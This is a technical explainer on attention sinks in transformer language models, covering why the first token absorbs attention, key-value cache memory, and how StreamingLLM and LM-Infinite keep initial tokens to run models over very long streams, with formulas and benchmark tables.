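# Attention sinks in transformers: from a finding about attention maps to streaming inference and new attention designs

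## Softmax attention, the key-value cache and attention sinks

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all of today's large language models. They process text as a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from most later tokens even though its content is of little use to them. In most trained language models, the first token of the text is a sink, whatever that token is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) named the phenomenon and introduced StreamingLLM, which builds on it to run a model on endless text with a fixed amount of memory. Some models released since 2025 change the attention formula in ways that affect sinks. It is unclear whether the 2023 observation led to those changes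 or ordinary engineering would have produced them anyway.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A token is a chunk of text, about four English characters on average according to NVIDIA's *Mastering LLM Techniques*, a guide to running language models. Much of the research on sinks uses Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. It turns each input token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes these vectors through 32 layers in sequence. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

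Each block reads the vector it receives, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so an extreme number added by an early layer can travel through most of the network. A block with an output near zero leaves the token's representation nearly unchanged, which is effectively a no-op.

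The attention block has several heads that work in parallel (32 in Llama-2-7B), and each adds its output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe a head as copying information from one token's residual stream to another's. They describe which token it copies from as separate from what it copies. This separation makes sinks possible, because a head can put nearly all of its attention on a token and copy almost nothing from it.

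### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

For every token $i$ a head computes three vectors from the residual stream, using matrices that the model learned in training: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys determine where the head attends. Values are what it moves. The head compares the query of the current token with the key of each token $j$ up to and including the current one, and gets a score

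$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would make training harder. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

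*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this formula along with the transformer. The sums stop at $i$ because a causal mask hides all later tokens, so the model can't see the token it is learning to predict.

Add up the weights of one token and the numerator becomes identical to the denominator:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}} = 1.$$

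An exponential is always positive, so no visible token ever gets a weight of exactly zero. Softmax also responds only to differences between scores, so lowering every score by the same amount has no effect. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 give exactly the same weights, because subtracting 100 from every score divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. Even when no earlier token is relevant, a head therefore cannot use low scores to attend to nothing, and its weights still add up to 1.

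The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head, and its vectors do not depend on the rest of the text. Every later token can attend to it.

The formula also does not depend on word order, so within a single layer, shuffling the earlier tokens leaves each one's weight unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a vector for each absolute position to the token vectors, while most current models use relative position encoding, which makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), the variant in the Llama models, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so their product depends on position only through the difference between the two positions. ALiBi, another variant, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance from the score.

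### The key-value cache

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it, in every layer. The causal mask keeps these fixed as the text grows, because each token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Serving software therefore stores them in GPU memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them at each step. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) describe this routine in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. The model processes the user's prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache, then computes only one new key and value per head for each token it generates.

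The size of the cache is a matter of multiplication. Each token needs one set of keys and one of values in each layer. In Llama-2-7B each set comes to 4,096 numbers across all the heads, and a number at the usual 16-bit precision takes 2 bytes:

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.5 \text{ MB per token}.$$

At 4,096 tokens, the longest text Meta trained the model to handle, the cache takes about 2 GB. NVIDIA gives the same example and puts the model's parameters at about 14 GB, so the cache for one full-length conversation adds about a seventh to the memory the model already needs.

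Larger models and longer texts need much larger caches. Kwon and colleagues put the cache of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, at 800 KB per token. *vToken* (2026), a paper on reclaiming cache memory, calculates that a Llama model of the same size needs more than 25 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens. A server must also hold a separate cache for each conversation it is running (apart from any text the conversations share), so the cache often limits how many users one processor can serve. One way to shrink the cache is grouped-query attention, used in Llama-2-70B, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. This reduces the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

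A model therefore cannot keep every token's keys and values in an endless conversation. Llama-2-7B's cache would take about 520 GB for a million tokens, and about 2 TB for the 4 million tokens on which Xiao and colleagues tested StreamingLLM. Generation also slows as the cache grows, because the model compares each new query with every stored key. Even with unlimited memory, models predict worse once a text runs beyond the lengths they were trained on. Developers have raised that limit a great deal since Llama-2, but each model still has one.

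To limit the size of the key-value cache, window attention keeps the most recent tokens and drops the oldest, so memory and time per token stay constant. Xiao and colleagues found that prediction deteriorates sharply as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. This finding made the study of sinks in language models a practical matter.

They measured the deterioration in perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and figures are comparable only on the same text. For example, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) measured 5.13 for Llama-2-7B on a set of Wikipedia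 articles and 8.11 on a set of old books.

### What counts as an attention sink

The definition has two parts. Many later tokens must give the token a high attention weight, and its content must be of little use to them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require both in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. They define a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and what it contributes, so high attention alone is not enough. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave out the second part. They call any position a sink if it attracts disproportionate attention across many queries, and treat its function as a separate question.

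The two-part definition fits the first token of a language model's input well. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) fed models tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so the first token carried no useful information for later ones. By their measure, 92% of the heads in Llama-2-7B had a sink on the first token with natural text, and 90% did with random tokens. The usual measures use only attention weights, so they test the first half of the definition without testing the second.

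The simplest of them is the first-token share, the average weight that the tokens of a text give to the first one. For a single head and a text of $T$ tokens, Gu and colleagues write it as

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}.$$

Averaging over heads and layers then gives a figure for the whole model. If attention were spread evenly over 4,096 tokens, the last of them would give the first a weight of 0.02%. Xiao and colleagues measured this weight in Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 texts, and found that in most layers above the bottom two it was often more than half. To reach one half against 4,095 other tokens with equal scores, the first token's score must be about 8.3 higher than theirs (the natural logarithm of 4,095), a gap too large to occur by accident in text after text.

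Gu and colleagues then count the heads in which the first-token share exceeds 0.3. By this measure, Llama-2-7B has a sink in 92% of its heads, Llama-3-8B in 99% and the older GPT-2 XL in 77%. Because the share tends to fall as the text gets longer, they compare models only at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. Percentages from papers that use different lengths are not directly comparable.

A stricter measure sets a threshold for every single query. In the version of Fesser and colleagues, a position $s$ is an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of queries if each query in the set gives it at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention:

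$$a_{is} \geq 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for every query } i \text{ in the set}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ the sink receives all of the attention. Gu and colleagues also write their cut-off of 0.3 as $\epsilon$, but theirs is the lowest average share that counts as a sink, while $\epsilon = 0.3$ in the formula above would require 70% from each query. The two measures can disagree about the same head. If half the tokens give the first token 0.9 of their attention and the other half give it 0.1, the first-token share is 0.5, which is above Gu and colleagues' cut-off. Under the threshold definition, the first token is a sink with $\epsilon = 0.1$ for the first half of the queries and not a sink for the second. The threshold definition can therefore show that a head uses the sink only for some tokens, which the average hides.

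Su and colleagues give a third criterion, under which the total attention a token receives must exceed the average total over all tokens by a factor as large as 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so that average is also 1, and a token in a 64-token text can receive at most 64. A factor of 1,000 is therefore possible only in texts of at least 1,000 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it corresponds to an average share of about 24%, which is not far from Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

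Any measure that covers only the first position will also miss sinks elsewhere. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break in a text draws heavy attention too. When Gu and colleagues filled the input with copies of one token, the share of heads with a first-token sink dropped to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. They proved that under relative position encoding, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical internal vectors, so the attention spreads over all of them.

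### What a sink is not

Sinks often occur together with massive activations, and papers sometimes conflate them. A massive activation is a single number in a token's hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a number as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in that hidden state. In Llama-2-7B they found at most four massive activations among some 40,000 numbers. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. They occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. From the layer after they appear, attention concentrates on those same tokens.

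Attention sinks and unusually large activations overlap closely, but one can occur without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed in a single design choice. In the ordinary version, 46% of heads had a sink by Gu and colleagues' measure, and the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a normalization step at the end of each block reduced the largest activation to 520, but 45% of heads still had sinks. Replacing normalization with a function that squashes each number separately reduced the largest activation to 153, while the share of heads with sinks rose to 61%. Perplexity hardly changed in either case.

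Models also vary in how much they depend on their massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set these activations to zero in two Llama-2 models, prediction collapsed. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of models. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to nearly 9,000, while Falcon-2-11B's rose only from 4.91 to 5.28. A result about massive activations is therefore weak evidence about sinks unless somebody has measured both.

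A sink also differs from a token that gets attention because it is informative. In a sentence that begins "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and she", a head may well attend from "she" back to "Curie", and replacing "Curie" with another name would change what the head carries forward. Replacing a sink token makes little difference. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model still attended to the line breaks. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B the value vectors of the first token are much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds little to its output.

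An attention map alone does not show whether a sink contributes anything to the output, and Fesser and colleagues have the best evidence of this. They studied vision transformers, in which the tokens are patches of an image. Some of the tokens they detected as sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal size, and setting those values to zero changed the model's final representations very little. Others had values of normal size and added nearly the same vector to every patch, and removing that contribution did matter. Only the first group meets the two-part definition of a sink, because the model uses what the second group contributes. Image models have no causal mask, so the proportions may be quite different in language models, but one still has to check the values before concluding from a high first-token share that the first token contributes nothing.

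Finally, sinks are easy to confuse with models' uneven use of long texts. Models tend to answer less accurately when the fact they need is in the middle of a long text than when it is near the beginning or end. A sink is a pattern in attention weights, and a heavy weight on the first token does not mean the model makes good use of the opening paragraphs. Keeping the sink in the cache does not fix the problem either. Xiao and colleagues tested a long-context version of Llama-2-7B with the first four tokens and the latest 16,380 in its cache. It answered 78% of questions correctly when the answer was 460 tokens back, and 46% when it was 9,200 tokens back, still well inside the cache.

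## Why a model fails when its first tokens are dropped, and how keeping four repairs it

### Four ways to run a model on a stream

A chatbot that runs all day needs a way to manage its growing key-value cache. Xiao and colleagues compared four methods by running Llama-2-13B on the first book of PG19, a test set of 100 old books. The book is about 65,000 tokens long, roughly sixteen times the length Meta trained the model to handle.

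With a full cache, the number of comparisons between queries and keys over a text of $T$ tokens grows as $T^2$, and memory grows with $T$. Window attention keeps only the latest $L$ tokens in its cache, which cuts the comparisons to about $T \times L$ and keeps memory constant. Recomputing the window also keeps memory constant, but the model recomputes the keys and values of the latest $L$ tokens at every step, so the comparisons grow as $T \times L^2$. StreamingLLM needs the same number of comparisons and the same memory as window attention because its cache has the same fixed size, but the first four tokens of the stream stay in it permanently.

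| Method | Tokens the model can attend to | Comparisons grow as | Perplexity, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | all so far | $T^2$ | 5,641 |
| Window attention | latest $L$ | $T \times L$ | 5,158 |
| Recomputing the window | latest $L$, processed afresh | $T \times L^2$ | 5.43 |
| Kept sink tokens (StreamingLLM) | first 4 and the latest $L-4$ | $T \times L$ | 5.40 |

A perplexity of 5.40 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 18.5%, as a geometric average. At a perplexity of 5,158, that probability is about 0.02%. Guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so the broken model still does better than chance, but its output is unusable.

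The full cache fails because of the length of the text. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, ran Llama-2-7B on scientific papers and measured a perplexity of 3.4 after 2,000 tokens, 3.8 after 4,000 and about 8,500 after 8,000. Past that point the model produced strings of "of the", brackets and commas, and a little beyond 10,000 tokens its probabilities became NaN (not a number). They trace the failure to two changes. Past 4,096 tokens, some distances between tokens are longer than any in training, and the largest attention scores rise well above their usual range. Attention also spreads over more tokens than it did in training. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the entropy of the weights over $n$ tokens (a measure of how even they are) is at least $\ln n - 2B$, which grows with the length of the text.

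Window attention avoids both problems but still fails. In a test on 20,000-token texts, Xiao and colleagues set window attention's cache to half the trained length or less, so that it and the full cache would fail at different points. The full cache failed when the text passed the trained length. Window attention failed earlier, as soon as the text outgrew its cache and the first token was dropped.

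The loss of older text does not explain the failure. Both methods predict from the same recent tokens, yet perplexity is 5,158 under window attention and 5.43 when the model recomputes the window. The difference lies in how the model computed the keys and values of those tokens. When it recomputes the window, the oldest token is at the start of the input and becomes the sink, as the first token of almost any input does. Under window attention, the oldest token in the cache still has the key it received in the middle of the text, when a different token was the sink. Once that earlier sink is dropped, the cache may hold no strong sink.

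Recomputation is therefore a good standard for quality, but it takes a great deal of compute. By the formulas above, with a window of 1,024 tokens, it needs more comparisons than the full cache until the text is longer than $L^2$ tokens, or about a million.

### What dropping the sink does to the other weights

If the first token has by far the highest score, its term makes up most of the softmax denominator:

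$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \sum_{l=2}^{i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad e^{s_{i1}} \gg e^{s_{il}}.$$

Removing the first token from the cache removes its term from the denominator and leaves the other scores as they were. Every remaining weight then grows by the same factor:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}.$$

Suppose an attention head has 1,024 tokens in its cache and gives 80% of its attention to the first. The other 1,023 share the remaining 20%, or about 0.02% each on average. If the first token is dropped, those 1,023 tokens share 100%, or about 0.1% each. Each token's weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, while the ratios among them stay the same.

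This changes the head's output, which is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights. In models where the sink's value vector is small, as it is in Llama-3-8B, attending to the sink adds next to nothing. Before the drop, the head in the example therefore added only a fifth of the average of the other tokens' values to the residual stream. After the drop it adds the whole average, a vector five times larger, and this affects every later layer. With half of the attention on the sink the factor would be 2, and with 95% it would be 20. Most of Llama-2-7B's heads have a first-token sink, so dropping the first token distorts most heads at once, in a way that never occurred in training.

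Xiao and colleagues infer this account from their attention maps and from when perplexity jumps. They did not trace the distortion from layer to layer. Han and colleagues explain the same collapse through the value vectors instead of the attention weights. They projected the hidden states of 32 texts after the second layer of Llama-2 onto a plane, and roughly the first 25 positions fell into two small regions far from all the others. They argue that because attention averages value vectors, its output can no longer reach the region where the first tokens' values lie once those tokens are dropped.

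Keeping the first tokens is the remedy under both accounts, so its success does not show which one is right. Later evidence favours the account based on attention weights. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks work much like key biases, which take up attention and may contribute nothing to the values. The first tokens' distinct position in a plot of hidden states also does not show that later tokens use the information stored there. Some heads may still use the first token's value, and Han and colleagues' account could be right for those heads.

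### Position matters and meaning hardly does

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first tokens of a book matter because of their content or their position. They replaced the first four tokens with four line breaks and kept those in the cache beside the latest 1,020 tokens. Llama-2-13B's perplexity on the same book was 5.60 with the line breaks, 5.40 with the original four tokens, and 5,158 with no initial tokens in the cache. The line breaks lowered the average probability of the correct next token from 18.5% to 17.9%. Perplexity therefore depended very little on which words started the book, but keeping some tokens in those positions lowered it about a thousandfold.

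Using line breaks as filler weakens the test, because in Llama-2 the first line break in a text often becomes a sink wherever it appears. A random word would have been a fairer substitute. Gu and colleagues' random-token texts, in which the sink still appeared, mostly address this problem. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, a September 2026 comparison of newer attention designs, accepts the same interpretation and calls the value of the first tokens structural rather than informational.

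### Why four tokens, and why some models barely need them

Xiao and colleagues then varied the number of initial tokens kept while holding the total cache size constant, at 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models. They measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens from the PG19 books.

| First tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (window attention) | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
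| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

In Llama-2-7B, keeping one initial token achieves about 96% of the reduction in log perplexity that keeping four achieves. The next three tokens still lower perplexity by about a fifth, from 11.88 to 9.59, but another four hardly help. One token is enough for MPT, Pythia and Falcon. Four is therefore a safe default based on Llama-2, and it takes up only 0.4% of a 1,024-token cache.

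Xiao and colleagues suggest that models come to rely on several first tokens because their training texts did not all begin with the same one. Llama-2's developers did put a start marker before each paragraph, but they cut the text into training chunks afterwards, so the first position usually held some random token. To support the idea, Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a fixed sink token, and it needed only that token. But the explanation applies equally to all four models in the table, and three of them needed only one token, so something else about Llama-2 must contribute.

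In the top row, where the first tokens are dropped, Llama-2-7B's perplexity is 350 times higher than when four of them are kept, and MPT-7B's is 31 times higher. Pythia-12B's is about 80% higher and Falcon-7B's about 48% higher, which are serious losses, but these models do not collapse. The September 2026 comparison describes perplexity as jumping "by orders of magnitude" when the first tokens leave the cache, but that is true of only two of the four models.

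Softmax alone can't explain why some of these models collapse and others don't, because all four use it. Nor can the position encoding, since Llama-2 uses RoPE, as Falcon and Pythia do, and MPT, which also collapses, uses ALiBi. Going by the formula above, Falcon and Pythia may give less attention to their first tokens, so that losing them inflates the other weights less. Other tokens in the recent window, such as full stops or line breaks, may also serve as sinks, or the later layers may tolerate the distortion better. Xiao and colleagues' attention maps of language models cover Llama-2 and small models that they trained on Pythia's recipe, so they don't show which explanation holds for the larger Falcon and Pythia models. However, the ordinary small model attended heavily to its first tokens in its deeper layers, and window attention raised its perplexity only from 18.05 to 27.87, so heavy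 attention to the first tokens doesn't always lead to collapse.

A sink on an attention map does not show how badly a model will fail without it. Models also differ in how much they depend on their massive activations. Llama-2 and MPT are useless when their first tokens are dropped but work when those tokens are kept. Falcon and Pythia still partly work without their first tokens, though keeping them improves both models a lot.

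### The algorithm

StreamingLLM needs no training and leaves the model's parameters alone. It changes only the handling of the cache, in every layer:

1. While the text still fits, run the model as usual and store each token's keys and values.
2. When the cache is full, drop the oldest token apart from the first four, which makes room for the newest.
3. Number the tokens in the cache from 0 upwards without gaps, and give the current token the next number.
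4. Compute the current token's attention over everything in the cache using these numbers, generate the next token, and return to step 2.

The small example in Xiao and colleagues' paper and conference slides numbers the tokens from 0 and uses a cache that holds four sink tokens and three recent ones.

| Generating token | Kept sink tokens | Recent tokens | Dropped so far | Positions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
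| 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | none | 0 to 7 |
| 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 0 to 7 |
| 9 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5 | 0 to 7 |

In the last row, tokens 4 and 5 have been dropped, and the model treats the remaining tokens, 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, as if they were at positions 0 to 7. This keeps the distances among the recent tokens correct. Tokens 6 and 9, for example, get positions 4 and 7, which are still three places apart. Only the distances from the recent tokens to the sinks change. Token 0 now appears seven places before token 9 instead of nine. After a million tokens with a cache of 1,024, it appears about a thousand places back instead of a million.

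Keeping the sinks would not be enough without the renumbering, because a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens was not trained on distances of a million. Han and colleagues tested a very similar setup on Llama-2's predecessor LLaMA-7B, which Meta trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. They let each token attend to the first tokens and a recent window but left the distances unchanged. Prediction broke down immediately after the trained length.

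The renumbering works differently for each position encoding. With RoPE, keys cached after rotation would keep their old positions, so StreamingLLM caches them before rotation and rotates them at every step according to their current place in the cache. This extra work grows in proportion to cache size, as the work of attention itself does.

ALiBi needs less adjustment, because the software only has to compute the distance penalty from positions in the cache. If it used the original text positions, the sink would gradually lose attention as the text grew. With a hypothetical penalty of 0.004 per token, a sink 1,000 tokens back loses 4 points from its score, while one a million tokens back loses 4,000 and gets almost no attention.

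*How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 retrospective from MIT HAN Lab, presents the method as a code sketch with three working lines, which take the first four tokens and the latest ones and join them. The sketch omits the handling of positions, which is harder to get right in practice.

### Four million tokens

For the longest test, Xiao and colleagues joined the 100 books of PG19 into one text and ran ten models over 4 million tokens. The models came from the Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families and had 2.8 to 70 billion parameters. The caches held 2,048 tokens for Llama-2 and 1,024 for the others. Perplexity stayed level to the end, with some movement at the boundaries between books. On shorter texts of 20,000 tokens, where recomputing the window was practical, keeping the first four tokens scored almost the same as recomputing.

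Once the cache is full, every step looks like the one before it, with the first four tokens, a fixed number of recent ones, and positions numbered from 0. If the model works at token 10,000, there is little reason for it to fail at token 4,000,000. The 4-million-token run does rule out slow drift, such as errors that build up in the cache over time. Drift was possible because each cached token's keys and values depend on tokens that have since left the cache.

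Perplexity is also a weak measure of how much a model can recall, since most next words depend on nearby text. Xiao and colleagues' test of cache sizes supports this. A larger cache gives a model more text to use, but Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from its best value of 9.08 with a cache of 2,048 tokens to 9.59 with 4,096. MPT-7B did best with the smallest cache they tried, scoring 14.12 with 256 tokens and 14.99 with 2,048.

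Hugging Face's *Attention Sinks in LLMs for endless fluency* describes the same behaviour in chat models. When the sink tokens were kept, models from the Llama, Mistral, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families stayed fluent over hundreds of successive prompts with constant memory use.

### How much faster

StreamingLLM's best-known number is a speedup of up to 22.2 times. The comparison is with recomputing the window, the only other method in the table that predicts well. Against plain window attention there is no speedup, since the two do the same amount of work. Xiao (2024), in *Efficient Deployment Algorithms for Large Language Models*, a master's thesis by the first author of the StreamingLLM paper, gives the time per generated token in milliseconds, measured on a single NVIDIA A6000 processor:

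| Cache size | Llama-2-7B, recomputing | Llama-2-7B, kept sinks | Llama-2-13B, recomputing | Llama-2-13B, kept sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 | 31 | 99 | 48 |
| 512 | 103 | 31 | 169 | 52 |
| 1,024 | 223 | 35 | 361 | 60 |
| 2,048 | 523 | 45 | 860 | 75 |
| 4,096 | 1,411 | 65 | 2,355 | 106 |

The 22.2-fold speedup comes from the bottom right, 2,355 divided by 106. For the larger model, the speedup is sixfold at 1,024 tokens and about twofold at 256. The two methods' memory use differs by at most about 2 GB at every size, because the model's parameters take up most of the memory.

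The baseline is also extreme because it rebuilds the whole window for every token. A server could instead let the cache fill up, drop the oldest thousand tokens, and reprocess the rest once. By the figures above, this reprocessing would take Llama-2-13B about 2.4 seconds per thousand new tokens, or 2.4 milliseconds per token on average. Users would notice an occasional pause, and the model would sometimes have 3,000 recent tokens instead of 4,000. Xiao and colleagues' timings do not include this variant.

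Han and colleagues compared their method with this kind of repeated truncation. Over 10,000 generated tokens, and with about the same amount of computation, their method scored about 5 points higher on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely generated text matches a reference. So the method does improve on a sensible baseline, but 22 times is not a fair estimate of the gain.

### Answering questions in a stream

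Perplexity shows that a model still predicts text well. To test whether chat models are still useful too, Xiao and colleagues used ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an easy and a challenging part. They joined all the questions and answers into one stream, fed it to three Llama-2 chat models with a cache of 1,024 tokens, and checked each model's reply to each question.

With the sink tokens kept, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 91.4% of the easy questions and 80.2% of the challenging ones correctly. It scored 91.3% and 78.5% when it received the questions one at a time instead of in a stream, and 0.1% and 0.3% with window attention. The smaller models showed the same pattern, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 71.3% on the easy questions to 3.6% under window attention. Keeping the full cache made the software run out of memory. The small gains over the one-at-a-time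 scores may come from earlier questions and answers in the cache, which can serve as worked examples.

Each ARC question contains everything the model needs to answer it, so this test measures whether the model still functions deep into a stream, not whether it can recall earlier text. To test recall, Xiao and colleagues built StreamEval, a long list of numbered lines that each assign a number of up to five digits to a register. Every ten lines, the model must give the number that appeared 20 lines earlier, about 460 tokens back. Models that kept the sink tokens maintained reasonable accuracy up to about 120,000 tokens. Window attention failed once the text outgrew the cache, and the full cache failed at the trained length. The method also worked with two models adapted to longer contexts, which could use a larger cache.

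### Endless text, but no longer memory

When a token leaves the cache, the model can no longer attend to it. Xiao and colleagues tested a long-context version of Llama-2-7B on StreamEval with different cache sizes, moving the answers further back from the queries. Accuracy fell to zero once the distance exceeded the cache size. With 2,048 tokens in the cache, the model answered 75% of the queries correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 back. With 4,096, accuracy was 68% at 3,450 tokens and zero at 4,600. With 8,192, it was 63% at 4,600 and zero at 9,200.

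In principle, a token still in the cache could pass on information it copied from a token that has since left. In this test, no usable information survived this way, at least for arbitrary numbers that there was no reason to carry forward.

The loss also affects instructions. On LongBench, a set of tasks on long documents, Xiao and colleagues compared StreamingLLM with a baseline that keeps only the first 1,750 and last 1,750 tokens of the input. With StreamingLLM keeping the first four tokens and the latest 3,496, Llama-2-7B-chat scored below the baseline on all six tasks. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, it scored 11.6 against 18.7. They suggest that the model had lost the prompt at the start of the input. When they kept the first 1,750 tokens instead of four, it scored 18.2, and its scores on the other tasks also came close to the baseline. A chat streamed with four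 kept tokens therefore loses its opening instructions after a while, unless the software keeps those in the cache too.

StreamingLLM lets a model with a short memory keep going for as long as one likes, but it doesn't lengthen that memory. Xiao and colleagues recommend the method for everyday conversation and short documents, and advise against it for summarizing or answering questions about long ones. One of their slides reads "Non-stop chatting ≠ Infinite context." The 4-million-token headline is easy to misread, since many people take "infinite-length inputs" to mean that the model can use all of the input.

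### LM-Infinite, a similar method from the same months

Han and colleagues posted LM-Infinite in August 2023, a month before the StreamingLLM paper appeared. They were studying why models fail on texts longer than those they were trained on, and they arrived at nearly the same fix. Each token attends to the first few tokens of the text and to the latest ones, up to the trained length. This leaves a column at the left edge of the attention map and a band along the diagonal, a shape they call Λ. They attribute the need for the first tokens to the unusual position of those tokens' hidden states, as described above.

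The handling of distances differs slightly. Where StreamingLLM renumbers the whole cache, LM-Infinite caps the distance:

$$d' = \min(d,\, L_{\text{train}}),$$

where $d$ is the true distance between two tokens and $L_{\text{train}}$ the length of the training texts. Recent tokens keep their true distances, and all the far-away first tokens appear to stand exactly $L_{\text{train}}$ places back. For RoPE, the software leaves the keys of the first tokens unrotated and rotates every query to that fixed distance. For ALiBi, it stops the penalty from growing any further. In both methods the sinks end up at a distance that the model has met in training. LM-Infinite puts them all at the same one, while StreamingLLM keeps them in order.

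In the ablation on LLaMA-7B, prediction stayed stable over 8,000 tokens only when the Λ-shaped pattern and the cap on distances were used together. With the pattern alone, the model failed just past the trained length, as the unmodified model did. With the cap alone, perplexity climbed steadily because the model still attended to more and more tokens. Window attention was the second-worst version.

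Han and colleagues also varied the number of first tokens, on texts of 16,000 tokens. They report the average negative log-probability of the next token, which converts to perplexity as follows:

| First tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 6.43 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.81 | 4.96 |
| Perplexity | 620 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 143 |

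These experiments, by a second group, confirm that keeping one token gives nearly all the benefit. They also show an upper limit that Xiao and colleagues did not run into. Keeping more than a few hundred first tokens does harm, probably because they are added to a full window, so the model attends to more tokens than it did in training. The first tokens also all appear at the same distance, which blurs their order. Xiao and colleagues could safely keep 1,750 first tokens because they shortened the recent part to match and numbered all the tokens in sequence.

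With the method in place, Llama-2-7B's perplexity on scientific papers was 3.3 at 8,000 tokens, compared with about 8,500 for the unmodified model, and 6.5 at 32,000 tokens. Han and colleagues also ran it over 200 million tokens of papers drawn at random, with repeats. They present this as an advantage over StreamingLLM's 4 million and attribute it to Xiao and colleagues feeding in one token at a time. That is a difference in how fast the software can process a test text. For the reason already given, a longer run of this kind adds little evidence about the model.

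Their efficiency figures aren't comparable with the 22.2 because their baseline is full attention over the whole text, which produces nonsense at 32,000 tokens. On texts of that length, Llama-2-7B generated a token in 2.70 seconds instead of 7.34 and used 4.41 GB of memory per text instead of 33.2 GB.

LM-Infinite also differs in an optional addition that lets each head in the upper layers attend to the five highest-scoring tokens from the middle of the text. Han and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model has to find a passkey hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. Across lengths from 6,000 to 16,000 tokens, Llama-2-7B-chat found the key 81% of the time, compared with 44% when they cut the text to its last 4,000 tokens and never when they gave it the whole text unchanged. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, the gain over cutting was much smaller, from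 30.1 to 31.3 points.

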